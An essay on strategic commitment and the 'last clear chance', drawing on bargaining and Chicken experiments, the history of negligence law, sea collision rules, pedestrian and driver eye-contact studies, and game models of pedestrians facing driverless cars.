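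In a study by Kandel and colleagues, participants recognised that giving up information could lead a partner to cooperate more, and they gave it up about as often as rational players would.

### Responders who can name a figure

The B players in Copenhagen could refuse to look, but they couldn't bind themselves to a demand in advance. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let players do that. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena, Germany, divided 12 euros in 16 rounds, with a new opponent each time. A proposer offered a division, and a responder set the smallest share he would accept. If the offer was too low, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

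In the ordinary version, known as the ultimatum game, the proposer makes his offer without knowing the responder's minimum. In a second version, the responder first commits to a minimum that the proposer sees. The responder can raise this minimum later but can't lower it. In a third version, each player commits to a minimum share for himself at the same moment, and the proposer makes his offer once both have seen the commitments.

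If the players care only about money, the proposer should take all 12 euros in the ordinary game. A responder who can commit himself first should demand 10, which leaves the proposer with the 2 euros he would get without a deal. The proposer then has the last clear chance to save the deal, and the theory assumes that he will take it even though he gains nothing by it. The third version should end the same way, because the proposer should not commit himself when he can wait and fit his offer to the responder's demand.

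No responder demanded 10. The most common commitment was 6, an equal split, and Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average at about 6.4. The proposers in the ordinary game had the same strategic advantage but were less restrained. Seven of them tried to keep 10 euros or more, a total of 39 times.

By the last round, responders who could make even these modest commitments earned about 2.3 euros more than responders in the ordinary game, while proposers earned about the same. As in Copenhagen, the extra money came from agreements that would otherwise have failed. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could.

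The last figure is surprising because the version in which both players commit at once is the case of the crossing letters and should be the most dangerous. Proposers did commit, contrary to the prediction, but almost everyone on both sides came to demand 5 or 6 euros, so their commitments rarely clashed. Responders were also less likely to demand more than 6 euros when both sides could commit than when only responders could. That fits Schelling's view that the fear of a clash discourages people from committing, but the evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) that Chlaß and Miettinen discuss, responders committed in much the same way whether or not they had learned of the proposer's commitment.

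Twelve euros can also be split equally, which is an obvious compromise. Unlike two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels and crash, two players who both commit to an equal split have a deal that neither wants to leave.

Chlaß and Miettinen consider several reasons why responders asked for so little. A dislike of unequal shares can't be the whole explanation, because it should have restrained the proposers in the ordinary game just as much. Another possible explanation is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. This fits the results of the first two versions. In the third, it implies that proposers would commit themselves to less than responders did, but by the last round there was no difference between them.

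They prefer two other explanations. The first is that people return kindness for kindness, so a responder who leaves the proposer some good options can expect better treatment than one who takes them away. The second is that people care about having equal opportunities as well as equal money. In the ordinary game, the proposer can choose among many divisions while the responder can only accept or refuse, and a responder may want compensation for this. A questionnaire on moral judgement gives the second explanation some support, since participants who reasoned in terms of equal rights tended to behave as it predicts. But the two explanations predict much the same bargaining, so the offers and commitments alone can't show which is right.

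The responders may also have feared that the proposer would refuse. Since nobody demanded 10, the experiment can't show whether proposers would have given in. Poulsen describes an experiment he ran with Jonathan Tan that suggests many would not. Responders bound themselves to a minimum while proposers decided whether to see it. Many proposers declined to look and offered half. Many of those who did look refused to hand over most of the money, even when they saw that the responder had committed himself to the largest possible share and knew that refusing would cost them money.

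Poulsen also summarises an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) in which responders bargained through agents, much as Schelling's directors do through their purchasing agent. The proposer could see the agent's contract, so a responder could have promised to pay the agent only if he brought back nearly everything. None did, but the responders' share still rose from 39.2 to 48.8 percent, while the proposers' share fell from 49.2 to 39.4 percent. This time the responders gained at the proposers' expense, since failed bargains wasted about as much money as before. But the side with the power to commit itself again ended up with about half.

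### Chicken for money

In the laboratory, the nearest equivalent to throwing out the steering wheel is a first move that the other player can see. Brandts and Charness (1998), in *Hot vs. Cold*, had students in Barcelona play Chicken. A player got 1,400 pesetas for going straight while the other gave way, 1,200 if both gave way, 600 for giving way alone and 400 in a collision. A dollar was worth about 150 pesetas at the time. In 80 pairings, the second player saw the first player's move before choosing.

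Half the first players went straight. Of the 40 second players who saw this, 35 gave way and 5 chose the collision. The players who went straight averaged 1,275 pesetas, and those who gave way averaged a little over 900. Having time to think about the choice in the abstract made no real difference. In another version, second players had to say in advance how they would answer each move, and 4 out of 38 chose to collide if the first player went straight.

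The five who collided each gave up only 200 pesetas, about $1.30, to take 1,000 from a player who had tried to push them around. Presumably fewer people would take revenge if the crash could kill them. But the first player also stands to lose more in a worse crash. If a collision had cost him 10,000 pesetas, about $67, and second players had still chosen it one time in eight, going straight would have lost him money on average.

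Other experiments let players talk first. A player who can send a message but can't receive one is in the position of Schelling's wife after she has hung up. In *Cheap talk in the game of chicken*, a master's thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, 180 participants played Chicken with no messages, one-way messages or messages in both directions. Players who could only send messages used them to "take charge" of the game, while players who could both send messages became more cooperative. But one-way messages did not significantly increase the share of games in which exactly one player gave way, so the other player evidently didn't always comply.

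These messages were not binding. Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, studied how far people believe such announcements in Chicken and two other games. Senders mostly told the truth, even when they had a reason to lie, and did so more often when the receiver could check whether they had lied to their previous partner. But when a sender's message contradicted what he had done in the previous round, the players did about as badly as they did without messages. The stakes were tiny. Each round of Chicken gave a player some chance of winning a dollar, 50 percent if he alone gave way and 40 percent if neither did, so refusing to yield to an aggressive opponent cost him ten cents on average.

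Players also collide when no one has made a commitment or lost contact. The University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere* describes an experiment in which 37 percent of players carried on rather than back down in a single round of Chicken. In a version with four stages and the same final payoffs, 79 percent of those who reached the last stage carried on. The university attributes the higher rate partly to "frog-boiling", in which people drift into a danger they would have avoided if they had met it all at once. But many of the players most willing to yield had already backed down before the last stage, which could explain much of the difference even if nobody's attitude had changed.

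## Collision law: who answers for having no brakes

Schelling borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from the courts, which used it to decide who should pay for an accident when both parties had been careless. Under the common law, a person harmed by someone else's negligence could normally recover his whole loss. But if his own negligence had contributed to the accident, he recovered nothing, even if he had been only slightly careless and the other party extremely so. Lawyers call this defence contributory negligence.

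Contributory negligence first appeared in England in Butterfield v Forrester (1809). Forrester had put a pole in the road beside his house while making repairs. Butterfield, riding fast at about eight in the evening, hit the pole and fell off his horse. A witness said it was still light enough to see 100 yards ahead. The court held that a rider using ordinary care would have avoided the pole, so Forrester owed him nothing.

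In Davies v Mann (1842), Davies had fettered his donkey and left it at the side of the road, where Mann's wagon ran into it at a "smartish pace" and killed it. Although leaving the donkey there was careless, the court let Davies recover damages because the donkey couldn't get out of the way and the driver could have slowed down. Davies had, presumably unintentionally, put the driver in the same position as Schelling's bulldozer operator.

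The Alberta Law Reform Institute's *Last Clear Chance Rule* (1997) describes the doctrine as the second of two corrections to the law of negligence. Courts first made negligent defendants pay for everything. That seemed unjust when the victim was partly to blame, so they gave careless victims nothing. That was also sometimes unjust, so they let a careless victim recover everything if the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the accident. In theory the rule applied to plaintiffs too, and a plaintiff who had the last chance got nothing. MacIntyre's *Last Clear Chance After Thirty Years Under the Apportionment Statutes* compares the result to a see-saw, with the entire loss always at one end or the other.

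### Helpless or merely inattentive

Unlike a fettered donkey, most people who wander in front of a streetcar can save themselves until the last moment by looking up and moving. The Yale law professor Fleming James sorted the American decisions on this point and found roughly the following pattern.

| | Victim could no longer escape | Victim could have escaped by paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Defendant saw the danger** | Victim recovered everywhere | Victim recovered in most states |
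| **Defendant should have seen it but didn't** | Victim recovered in most states | Victim rarely recovered |

The top right-hand corner is hard to explain by asking who had the last chance. In *Last Clear Chance* (1938), James gives the example of a deaf man who walks towards a streetcar track without looking. The motorman sees him and sounds the gong, but stupidly fails to realise that he hasn't heard it. The streetcar needs 40 feet to stop, while the pedestrian could stop immediately. The pedestrian therefore has the last chance, but most courts still made the streetcar company pay. James concluded that the motorman's opportunity was better than the pedestrian's but not later.

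The deaf man could stop, but nothing the motorman does will give him a reason to, so he is unreachable but not committed. Once the motorman has cause to realise this, he can no longer count on the man to stop and has to act as if the man could not. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of American accident law by the American Law Institute, let an inattentive victim recover only if the defendant knew of the victim's situation and had reason to realise that he was inattentive. Without such a sign, James notes, a driver could assume that a pedestrian would take care of himself. Being unreachable therefore shifted the burden in court only if the other party could tell, as in the game between drivers A and B.

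### A bad brake and a good motorman

The doctrine helped a careless victim who had made himself helpless, and a defendant who had no way of stopping might hope for the same treatment. The leading case on that question is *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach* (1915), decided by the Privy Council, the court in London that then heard final appeals from Canada.

A man named Sands was a passenger in a wagon approaching an electric railway company's level crossing. Apparently neither he nor the driver looked along the track until they were too close to stop. The motorman of a railway car saw the danger from about 400 feet away and braked at once. According to the evidence, good brakes would have stopped the car 100 feet short of the crossing, but its brakes were defective and it ran through. Sands died, and the jury found that he had been negligent.

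The Privy Council held the company liable because it had negligently sent the car out with bad brakes and could not rely on an incapacity that its own negligence had created. The company would have had a good defence if the only question were who could have acted last, because Sands's failure to look came later, when the motorman was already doing all he could. But the judges reasoned that allowing this defence would leave the company better off with "a bad brake but a good motorman" than with a good brake and a careless one.

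The New Zealand judge and legal writer John Salmond illustrated the same principle with a drunken man who drives his cart into another vehicle. The man can't excuse himself by proving that he was asleep at the bottom of the cart at the critical moment, because any chance he would have had to avoid the collision when sober counts as one he actually had.

This is a sensible policy towards carters and railway companies, but it is hard to confine. As James observed, courts that reasoned this way about defendants refused to do so about plaintiffs. Sands had also disabled himself, by not looking until it was too late to stop the wagon. If an opportunity lost through carelessness counts as a real one, both parties had the last clear chance, and the phrase no longer distinguishes between them.

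The High Court of Australia's *Alford v. Magee* (1952) traced much of the later confusion to this point. Salmond's textbook, first published in 1907, had stated the last-opportunity rule in a form juries could understand. To fit *Loach* into it, lawyers had to invent a "constructive last opportunity", and then had no clear way to keep this exception from displacing the rule. Salmond tried to fix his formula in the 1919 edition. He wrote in the preface that the common law on contributory negligence was "essentially unsound", and that the only satisfactory course was to divide the loss, as courts already did for ships.

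### The other answer, from Utah

Most American courts that faced the question disagreed with the Privy Council. The Utah Supreme Court set out their side of the argument in *Anderson v. Bingham & Garfield Ry. Co.* (1950). On a dark night in 1947, Lloyd Anderson was driving towards a crossing as a diesel engine pushed fifteen freight cars across it. The only lights on the leading car were the lanterns of three crewmen, two of whom waved theirs at him while the engine's bell and whistle sounded. The engineer braked, but the train hit Anderson's car and pushed it 217 feet down the track. Anderson spent nearly six months in hospital.

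By the end of the trial, Anderson's only complaint was that the train's brakes were defective, in violation of a federal safety law. The jury found against him. He appealed, arguing that the judge had given confusing instructions about last clear chance, and the Utah court replied that the judge shouldn't have mentioned the doctrine at all. Running a train with bad brakes might be a greater wrong than driving inattentively, but it didn't happen later. With the brakes he had, the engineer had no opportunity to prevent the collision. Nor do people have to travel in a way that always gives them a last chance to rescue anyone who is careless.

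The court cited twelve American decisions on its side and four on the other. Its ruling also seemed to conflict with its own 1898 decision upholding a verdict against a streetcar company whose car killed a deaf fourteen-year-old boy on a Salt Lake City street. The motorman had rung his bell and the boy hadn't looked, but there was evidence that the car would have stopped in time if its brakes and motor had been in good condition. In 1950 the court limited the earlier decision to streetcars in cities, where pedestrians depend on the cars being easy to stop, and declined to say whether it was right.

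The Utah court had the better argument about the order of events, but its reasoning has a troubling consequence. James considered a Connecticut pedestrian who absent-mindedly strays into the path of a streetcar. The company might have to pay if the car was slow and had good brakes, because the motorman might have had time to stop after the man reached the track. It would owe nothing if the car was too fast to stop or had no brakes. An Ohio court had objected that this would let railways off whenever they broke the law on brakes.

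That went too far, because a railway still owed full damages to any careful person it injured. But the gap was large enough to affect a company's decisions. Suppose bad brakes cause ten accidents a year, each costing the victim $1,000, and six of the victims were careless. The company owes $10,000 under Loach and $4,000 under the Utah rule. If repairing the brakes costs $6,000, it will pay for the repair only under Loach.

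Neither rule would have protected Kahn's driver. American courts generally refused to let a defendant plead contributory negligence if his own conduct was wilful or wanton, and James notes that this applied to bad equipment and excessive speed too. Someone who throws out his steering wheel to frighten another driver is surely wanton, so he would have gained little from the Utah rule, which favoured people who had lost control by neglect.

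### Having no eyes

Fowler Harper, the author of a treatise on torts, thought the law should treat a driver in dark glasses differently from one without brakes. He accepted the principle of Loach for a defendant who lacked the equipment to discover the danger, such as a headlight, because a duty to look would mean little if a driver could avoid it by making himself unable to see. But he thought a defendant who had seen the danger and then couldn't stop should escape liability, because by that time the defendant was as helpless as the victim.

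James could find no basis for treating neglected brakes differently from neglected headlights. A driver has to avoid what a reasonable man would have avoided, just as he has to see what a reasonable man would have seen. If his past neglect of the headlights counts against him, his past neglect of the brakes should too. James would have excused both, because in his view a blind man's failure to see is no more negligent if he lost his sight through foolhardiness.

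Judges were less lenient with drivers who gave up their view of the road and kept going. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Stanley v. The National Fruit Company Limited* (1930), a pedestrian in Saskatoon had stopped partway across an intersection to let traffic pass. A car and a Ford sedan passed him safely. A truck was following six or eight feet behind the sedan, so close that its driver couldn't see the man. The truck took the corner more widely and hit him. The driver said he had braked as soon as the sedan was out of the way.

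Three of the five judges held the company liable. They saw no difference between this driver and one who had let somebody bandage his eyes. The driver could have kept further back or slowed down until he could stop within the distance he could see. The two dissenting judges wanted a new trial, partly because nobody had considered whether this was disabling negligence of the kind in Loach.

A party can also be at fault for failing to warn the other. In a 1904 case that the High Court of Australia discusses in Alford v Magee, a woman waited at a level crossing for a train to pass, then walked behind it onto a second line without looking. A train coming the other way hit her. Its driver couldn't have seen her in time, and she could still have stopped when he no longer could, so the last chance was hers. But he hadn't sounded his whistle, and the court held that a jury could blame the railway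 for that. If he had whistled, she might have stopped. A train needs some distance to stop, and the railway couldn't leave her with the burden of avoiding it without warning her that it was coming.

### Sharing the loss

Courts needed to find the last wrongdoer only because they wouldn't divide the loss. In 1839, three years before the donkey case, an English jury awarded a boat owner half his damages because "there were faults on both sides". James reports that the Chief Justice let the verdict stand, but other judges didn't adopt the idea of dividing damages.

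Legislatures eventually provided for dividing losses between the parties. Quebec was already doing so by 1899, according to the article *Avoiding Last Clear Chance*, which calls the common-law rule "capricious, unpredictable and often unfair". British Columbia had a statute by the time the electric railway company returned to the Privy Council over another death, in *Nance v British Columbia Electric Rly. Company Ltd*. Britain followed with the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, which lets a court reduce damages by the amount it thinks just given the claimant's share of responsibility. Most American states later adopted similar rules, called comparative negligence.

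Brown and Yhard, in *Debating Contributory Negligence in Canada, 1914-1949*, found that many lawyers who disliked the old law thought it was too hard on victims, while business people often complained that judges and juries refused to find sympathetic plaintiffs negligent. James, too, believed that American juries were already quietly comparing faults. On his account, last clear chance survived because a person who fails to act in a crisis usually seems more blameworthy than one who failed to prepare for it. The doctrine roughly approximated a comparison of faults, but gave the wrong result whenever the more blameworthy party wasn't the last to be negligent.

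Under apportionment, the problem in Loach nearly disappears. A court can count the bad brakes against the company and the failure to look against Sands without deciding which came last. If it put 60 percent of the fault on the company and 40 percent on him, his family would recover 60 percent of their loss. In the example of the ten accidents, the company would owe $7,600 under the same split, so the $6,000 repair would still be worthwhile.

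In Cook v Teh, a road accident case, British Columbia's Court of Appeal later heard an argument like the railway company's. The defendant had carelessly created a danger that he couldn't get out of, but said he wasn't liable because the plaintiff could have avoided the accident by keeping a proper lookout. Mr Justice Anderson, as quoted by the legal research company Alexi, called this an attempt to revive a doctrine that had "long since disappeared from the law of negligence". A driver who creates an emergency can't shift all the responsibility for it to someone else.

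Last clear chance did not disappear as completely elsewhere. Alberta's apportionment statute implied that the rule still applied if one party's fault came clearly after the other's and was separable from it. The province's Court of Appeal called the rule "the dandelion of causation analysis" because nobody had managed to get rid of it, and asked the government to repeal the relevant sections. The Alberta Law Reform Institute recommended repeal in 1979 and again in 1997. In the United States, the doctrine survives mainly in places where careless plaintiffs still recover nothing, such as Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia.

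### Carelessness as a first move

Economists who study accident law have asked how these rules affect people's behaviour before an accident. Suppose Davies can put his donkey in a safe place for £1. If he leaves it in the road, the wagon driver can avoid it by slowing down, which costs the driver £3 in lost time. If neither man acts, the wagon will kill the donkey, which is worth £20. The cheapest solution is for Davies to spend the £1.

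If careless owners recover nothing, Davies has good reason to spend £1 on moving his donkey. But if he forgets, the driver has no financial reason to spend £3 on slowing down, and a donkey worth £20 dies. Last clear chance gives the driver a reason, since he will spend £3 to avoid paying £20. Davies can then save his £1 by leaving the donkey where it is. Like a driver without a steering wheel, he leaves the other party to avoid the collision. The driver therefore spends £3 to avoid a danger that Davies could have removed for £1.

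Shavell (1983), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, analysed both sides of this difficulty. A good rule has to make the second party take care even after the first has failed to, without making it profitable for the first to fail. Wittman (1981), in *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs*, considered last clear chance alongside the rule that the victim of a broken contract must take reasonable steps to limit his loss. The party who broke the contract has to pay for those steps. Similarly, a road rule could charge Davies the driver's £3 while still making the driver pay for any donkey he hits. Davies would then prefer to spend £1, and the driver would still slow down if Davies didn't spend it.

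In practice nobody sues over a few minutes' delay. This is also the main weakness of apportionment as a remedy. If the driver always slows down, there is no accident and no loss to divide, so Davies keeps his advantage. Apportionment restrains him only to the extent that drivers fail to slow down. If he would bear half the loss of the donkey, he will spend £1 on its safety once he thinks that more than one driver in ten won't slow down in time. If last clear chance lets him recover the donkey's full value, he won't spend the £1, however high that risk is.

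Few people would risk their own bodies to exploit the rule, because damages don't make up for a lost leg. The incentive to exploit it is stronger when only property is at risk. Grady (1988), in *Common Law Control of Strategic Behavior*, discussed the sparks that railway engines threw onto neighbouring farms. A farmer who stacks his crop beside the line can leave it to the railway to prevent a fire. Grady argued that common-law courts had ways to control this sort of behaviour, which may be why the problem looks worse in a simple model than in the reported cases.

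### Right of way at sea

A party who forces others to give way can be liable for damages only when someone fails to do so. Rules of conduct can apply to him earlier, and the most elaborate rules for two parties on a collision course are those for ships. Admiralty courts also divided losses between ships long before the common law did so on land. The High Court of Australia cites the historian William Holdsworth's explanation that admiralty lawyers came from the Roman law tradition and based liability on fault. In Britain, a 1911 act required admiralty courts to divide the loss according to each ship's degree of fault.

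The steering rules in the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea begin with Rule 5, which requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means. A captain who chose not to see an approaching ship, like the students in Copenhagen who refused to look at a demand, would break this rule even if the ships never collided.

When two ships are in sight of each other and one (the give-way ship) has to keep out of the way, Rule 17 governs the other (the stand-on ship) in three stages. At first the stand-on ship must hold its course and speed, so that its path is predictable. Once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship isn't taking proper action, the stand-on ship may manoeuvre to avoid a collision. When the ships are so close that the give-way ship can't prevent a collision by its own action alone, the stand-on ship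 must do whatever will best help to avoid it.

The last stage resembles last clear chance but begins earlier. The ship with right of way must act as soon as the other can't prevent the collision alone, even if the other could still help. The rule expressly preserves the other ship's duty to give way. A captain who should give way but keeps going too long can therefore force the other ship to act, but he doesn't transfer his responsibility to it.

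A ship that can't manoeuvre to keep clear of others because of some exceptional circumstance, such as a broken rudder, shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. Most other vessels must then keep out of its way. The signal lets other ships see the loss of control while they can still act on it. Kahn's driver had to throw his steering wheel onto the road to achieve the same thing. In fog, when ships can't see each other, the ordinary rules on right of way don't apply. Every ship must go at a safe speed, and none may hold its course in the expectation that an unseen ship will give way.

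A last chance can also be too short to count. In a 1921 judgment about a collision at sea, which the Supreme Court of Canada quotes in Stanley, Lord Birkenhead said that when one ship's negligence makes a collision so threatening that the other ship has no real time to think, the other ship isn't negligent if it takes the wrong measure, even if the right one would have saved them both. The ship that created the emergency recovers nothing.

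## Traffic: drivers and pedestrians who do not look

Most conflicts over right of way never reach a court, because somebody gives way in time. Road users settle them within a second or two, often by where they look, and Schelling noticed that looking away can be an advantage.

He described a motorist at a busy intersection who knows that a policeman is directing traffic. If the motorist plainly sees the signal to stop and drives on, he is defying the policeman, who then has a reason and a duty to ticket him. If he avoids looking and takes a right of way he doesn't deserve, the policeman may think he is merely stupid and let him go. This motorist could stop whenever he liked, and he only seems unable to see the signal, since he could see it by turning his head.

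A policeman directing traffic may be glad when a driver pretends not to see his signal, since writing a ticket means leaving the traffic. Schelling observed that when a driver obviously did see the signal, the policeman does better not to have seen the driver, because otherwise he must go after him to protect the force's reputation. The collision here is a confrontation that neither wants, and either can prevent it by not noticing the other.

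A child who avoids a parent's warning glance does the same thing. He knows what the glance would mean and could behave himself, but unless he sees it, the parent doesn't have to punish him for ignoring a warning. Adults also avoid asking for permission when they expect to be refused.

Not looking helps in these cases because it gives the other person an excuse to do nothing. It can't help in the same way against a truck, because the driver has to do something. The pedestrian in *The Art of Commitment* who walks against the light in front of a truck can normally see it and stop. He gets across because the driver doesn't want to kill him, even though hitting him would hardly damage the truck. The protester lying in front of a bulldozer can also see it, but he can't get out of the way in time. A pedestrian on his feet can jump back until the last moment, and the driver can hope that he will.

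But a pedestrian who hasn't noticed the truck won't jump back. If the driver realises this, he has the last clear chance to avoid a collision while he is still much further away, so a pedestrian might make him yield by not looking.

### On the kerb and in the road

Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi (1975) had trained pedestrians start to cross in front of ordinary drivers, 960 times at two sites. Some looked at the oncoming car the whole time and tried to catch the driver's eye. Others seemed busy with a wallet or a paper, then set off looking straight ahead. Drivers slowed down or stopped more for the pedestrians who didn't look. The difference was statistically significant at one site and was in the same direction at the other, according to Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues in *Conditions that influence drivers’ yielding behaviour*.

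Forty years later, the psychologists Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier found the opposite. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, four students, two men and two women, waited beside four pedestrian crossings. They either stared at the driver's face until the car stopped or went past, or looked just above the driver's head. Among 2,560 drivers, 67.7 percent of those who were stared at stopped, compared with 55.1 percent of the others. The psychologists thought that drivers might have taken the stare as an order to stop, or that brief eye contact might have made them friendlier.

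The two results may not conflict, because Katz's pedestrians were already stepping into the road and Guéguen's were standing beside it. When someone walks out without looking, a driver has reason to think they will keep walking, but someone who stands on the kerb looking at nothing in particular may not want to cross at all, in which case the driver has no collision to avoid. Similarly, in the case of drivers A and B, B's blindness gave A a reason to yield only if A expected B to go straight.

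Bourquin and colleagues ran trials in Kalamazoo, Michigan, to test whether blind people should turn their heads towards drivers. An experimenter stood at the kerb holding a long white cane. At traffic lights, 60 percent of drivers turning right yielded when he faced forwards and 40 percent when he kept his face turned towards them. At the entrance to a roundabout, the figures were 35 and about 29 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the traffic-light test had only 20 trials of each behaviour, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as Guéguen's.

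A white cane shows drivers that the person can't see them. When the man held one at the kerb of the roundabout, it made no significant difference. Drivers at the entrance yielded to him 35 percent of the time with the cane and 30 percent without it. In an earlier experiment that Bourquin and colleagues describe, a pedestrian moved into the street, and drivers yielded significantly more often if he was using a cane prominently. The cane also worked better than a bright flag or an orange vest. It seems to have made drivers more likely to yield mainly or only when the pedestrian also stepped into the road.

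The observers in Kalamazoo also noticed that drivers who seemed busy with their phones tended not to yield. A pedestrian still on the kerb waits for such a driver to pass, and the driver probably doesn't realise that anyone gave way. But if the pedestrian has already stepped out, believing that all drivers can see him, the same inattention causes a crash.

### Pretending not to see in Mexico City

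Katz's pedestrians were acting on instructions, but the designer Don Norman, who once held a driving licence in Mexico City, claimed that drivers there did the same by choice. *Cross-national differences in drivers’ eye contact and traffic violations* (de Winter, Onkhar and Dodou, 2025) quotes his account of the city's traffic circles in the 1950s, where the trick was to hide from other drivers that you had seen them. If they knew you had noticed them, they would drive on at full speed and leave you to brake, but they had to avoid you if they thought you hadn't.

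Norman's driver had the glasses that look black from the outside but are clear from the inside, and he expected to escape blame for a crash because he "hadn't seen" the other car. The same excuse did not help the truck driver in Saskatoon. Norman thought it would not work in most of the United States either, because the rules there assign fault mechanically.

De Winter and colleagues found other writers who mentioned the trick, in Mexico and elsewhere, but no measurements of it. So they showed 3,857 drivers in 20 countries a picture of a chaotic roundabout. They asked the drivers whether they would avoid eye contact to improve their chances of getting in, whether they would make eye contact to do so, and why. One of the researchers sorted 600 of the written explanations, from Mexico, the United States and the Netherlands, without knowing which country each came from.

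Mexican drivers reported more honking, racing and open hostility than American ones, as Norman would have expected. But the countries differed more in drivers' reasons for making or avoiding eye contact than in how often they made it. Mexicans who avoided it tended to say they wanted to reduce tension or keep out of a conflict. Mexican drivers also often reported doing the reverse of Norman's trick, looking at the other driver to insist on their own right of way. Many drivers in richer countries thought eye contact unnecessary.

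The survey only partly supports Norman, and it isn't a strong test. People may not admit to an aggressive trick, and a driver who looks away by habit may sincerely describe it as avoiding trouble. Still, if drivers can claim the road either by staring or by looking away, neither method can be reliable. When one driver looks away, the other has to guess whether he hasn't seen him, is pretending not to have, or is about to give in.

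### Walkers with phones

Few pedestrians look at a phone to gain an advantage over others, so studying phone users shows what inattention does when it isn't a tactic. In *Mutual anticipation can contribute to self-organization in human crowds*, Murakami, Feliciani and colleagues (2021) studied groups walking towards each other, which normally sort themselves into lanes. A phone user at the front could disrupt this, but one further back made little difference because he could follow the person ahead.

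Pedestrians apparently judge where others mean to go from the movement of the whole body. The New York Times' *If you look at your phone while walking, you're an agent of chaos* (2021) instead explained the result by the direction of people's eyes, but a later experiment does not support this. *Spontaneous behavioral coordination between pedestrians emerges through mutual anticipation* (Murakami, Tomaru and colleagues, 2022) tracked the movements and eyes of pairs of people avoiding each other. The two normally adjusted their speed and angle to one another until they had passed. They coordinated less when one of them was visually distracted, but hiding only their gaze from each other made no difference. A phone apparently causes trouble because its user stops watching how other people move.

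In the later experiment, according to Univ Journal, people watched an oncoming phone user for significantly longer than a walker who was paying attention. The phone user leaves the other walker to do some of the work of avoiding a collision, much as Davies left it to other road users when he left his donkey in the road.

A pedestrian who is not looking might still help both himself and the person coming towards him by keeping to a straight line. Two people who meet on a pavement seldom care which side they pass on, but they can get in each other's way by being too responsive. *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking* (Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland, 2026) describes how this happens when each guesses wrongly which side the other will take. *Hesitant avoidance while walking* (Honma, Koyama and Kawamura, 2015) had already confirmed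 it with 17 pairs of walkers. The hesitation arose in a task where the walkers had to judge what the other would do, rather than in one where the direction was settled in advance. A walker who visibly holds his course settles for both people which side to pass on. One who drifts along looking at a screen and dodges people at the last moment gives up his own ability to respond and is unpredictable as well.

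Not looking is more dangerous around cars. *Cognitively Demanding Object Negotiation While Walking and Texting* summarises research which found that people who text while walking are 3.9 times as likely to do something unsafe when crossing a road. That number is less dramatic than it sounds, because failing to look both ways counts as unsafe. American emergency rooms treated about 1,500 pedestrians for injuries related to phone use in 2010, up from 250 in 2005, but phone use was also growing, so the rise doesn't measure how dangerous it is to use a phone on a single walk.

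Actually not looking is a poor tactic, even if Katz was right about drivers. Suppose a man steps out without looking ten times a day, and only one driver in 10,000 fails to notice him. He will get the right of way almost every time, but on average a car will hit him within three years. A man who only pretends not to look, as in Norman's story, can avoid most of those collisions by stepping back.

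### A car that always stops

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that pedestrians today usually yield to cars even where the law favours the pedestrian. They have far more to lose in a collision, and they can't rule out that the driver is inattentive or drunk. In remarks reported by UC Santa Cruz, he also mentioned the possibility that the driver is a sociopath. Sober, careful drivers therefore get priority partly because some other drivers are dangerous, without having to act drunk as Kahn's driver did.

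A driverless car that never drinks, never looks at a phone and always obeys the law removes a pedestrian's doubt about whether it will stop. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models the encounter as a game between the car and the pedestrian, which follows the logic of Ellsberg's critical risk. Suppose a pedestrian would save 20 seconds by stepping out, and would give up ten million seconds, nearly four months, to avoid a collision. He should step out if the chance that the car won't stop is below one in 500,000. He therefore waits if one human driver in 10,000 fails to react, but crosses if only one driverless car in a million fails.

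A pedestrian still has to leave a driverless car enough distance to brake, since even a car that detects everyone can't avoid a collision once it has lost the last clear chance. Within that limit, Millard-Ball expected people on foot to cross wherever they liked and cyclists to take up a whole lane. He imagined Manhattan gridlocked in 2050 and children playing basketball in residential streets. Driverless cars might also cut in front of one another, since each could be expected to brake. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give the streets over to pedestrians. This forecast is drawn from a model, and passengers may see it as more of a problem than pedestrians do.

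### The price of being believed

Engineers use the term "freezing robot" for a machine that keeps stopping for people and never gets anywhere. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) proposed dealing with this problem by letting the car play Chicken. In their model, Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian take turns approaching the same point. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square or two. If one goes slowly and the other goes fast, the faster one passes first and the conflict is over. If they make the same choice, they are still on course to collide.

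In a simplified version, a party loses one second by letting the other pass, and each loses 100 in a collision. If both slow down or neither does, they go on to the next turn, or collide if this turn is the last. Let *M* be the average number of seconds each loses if this turn doesn't settle the matter. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each slows down with probability (*M* − 1)/(2*M* − 1) and loses an average of *M*²/(2*M* − 1) seconds from this turn onwards. The solution works backwards from the last turn, where *M* is 100, and each turn's average loss becomes *M* for the turn before.

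| Turns left | Chance that each slows down on this turn | Average loss from here on, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 21.6% | 1.1 |
| 6 | 42.0% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 48.0% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 49.5% | 25.4 |
| 1 | 49.7% | 50.3 |

At a distance, neither has much reason to slow down, because there will be time to do it later. As they get closer and the danger grows, each becomes more likely to yield, but neither is ever certain to. Over the ten turns, they collide about once in 200 meetings. Fox and colleagues proved that in their model, if the two can signal their intentions only by their positions, the best strategies for both must include some chance of a collision.

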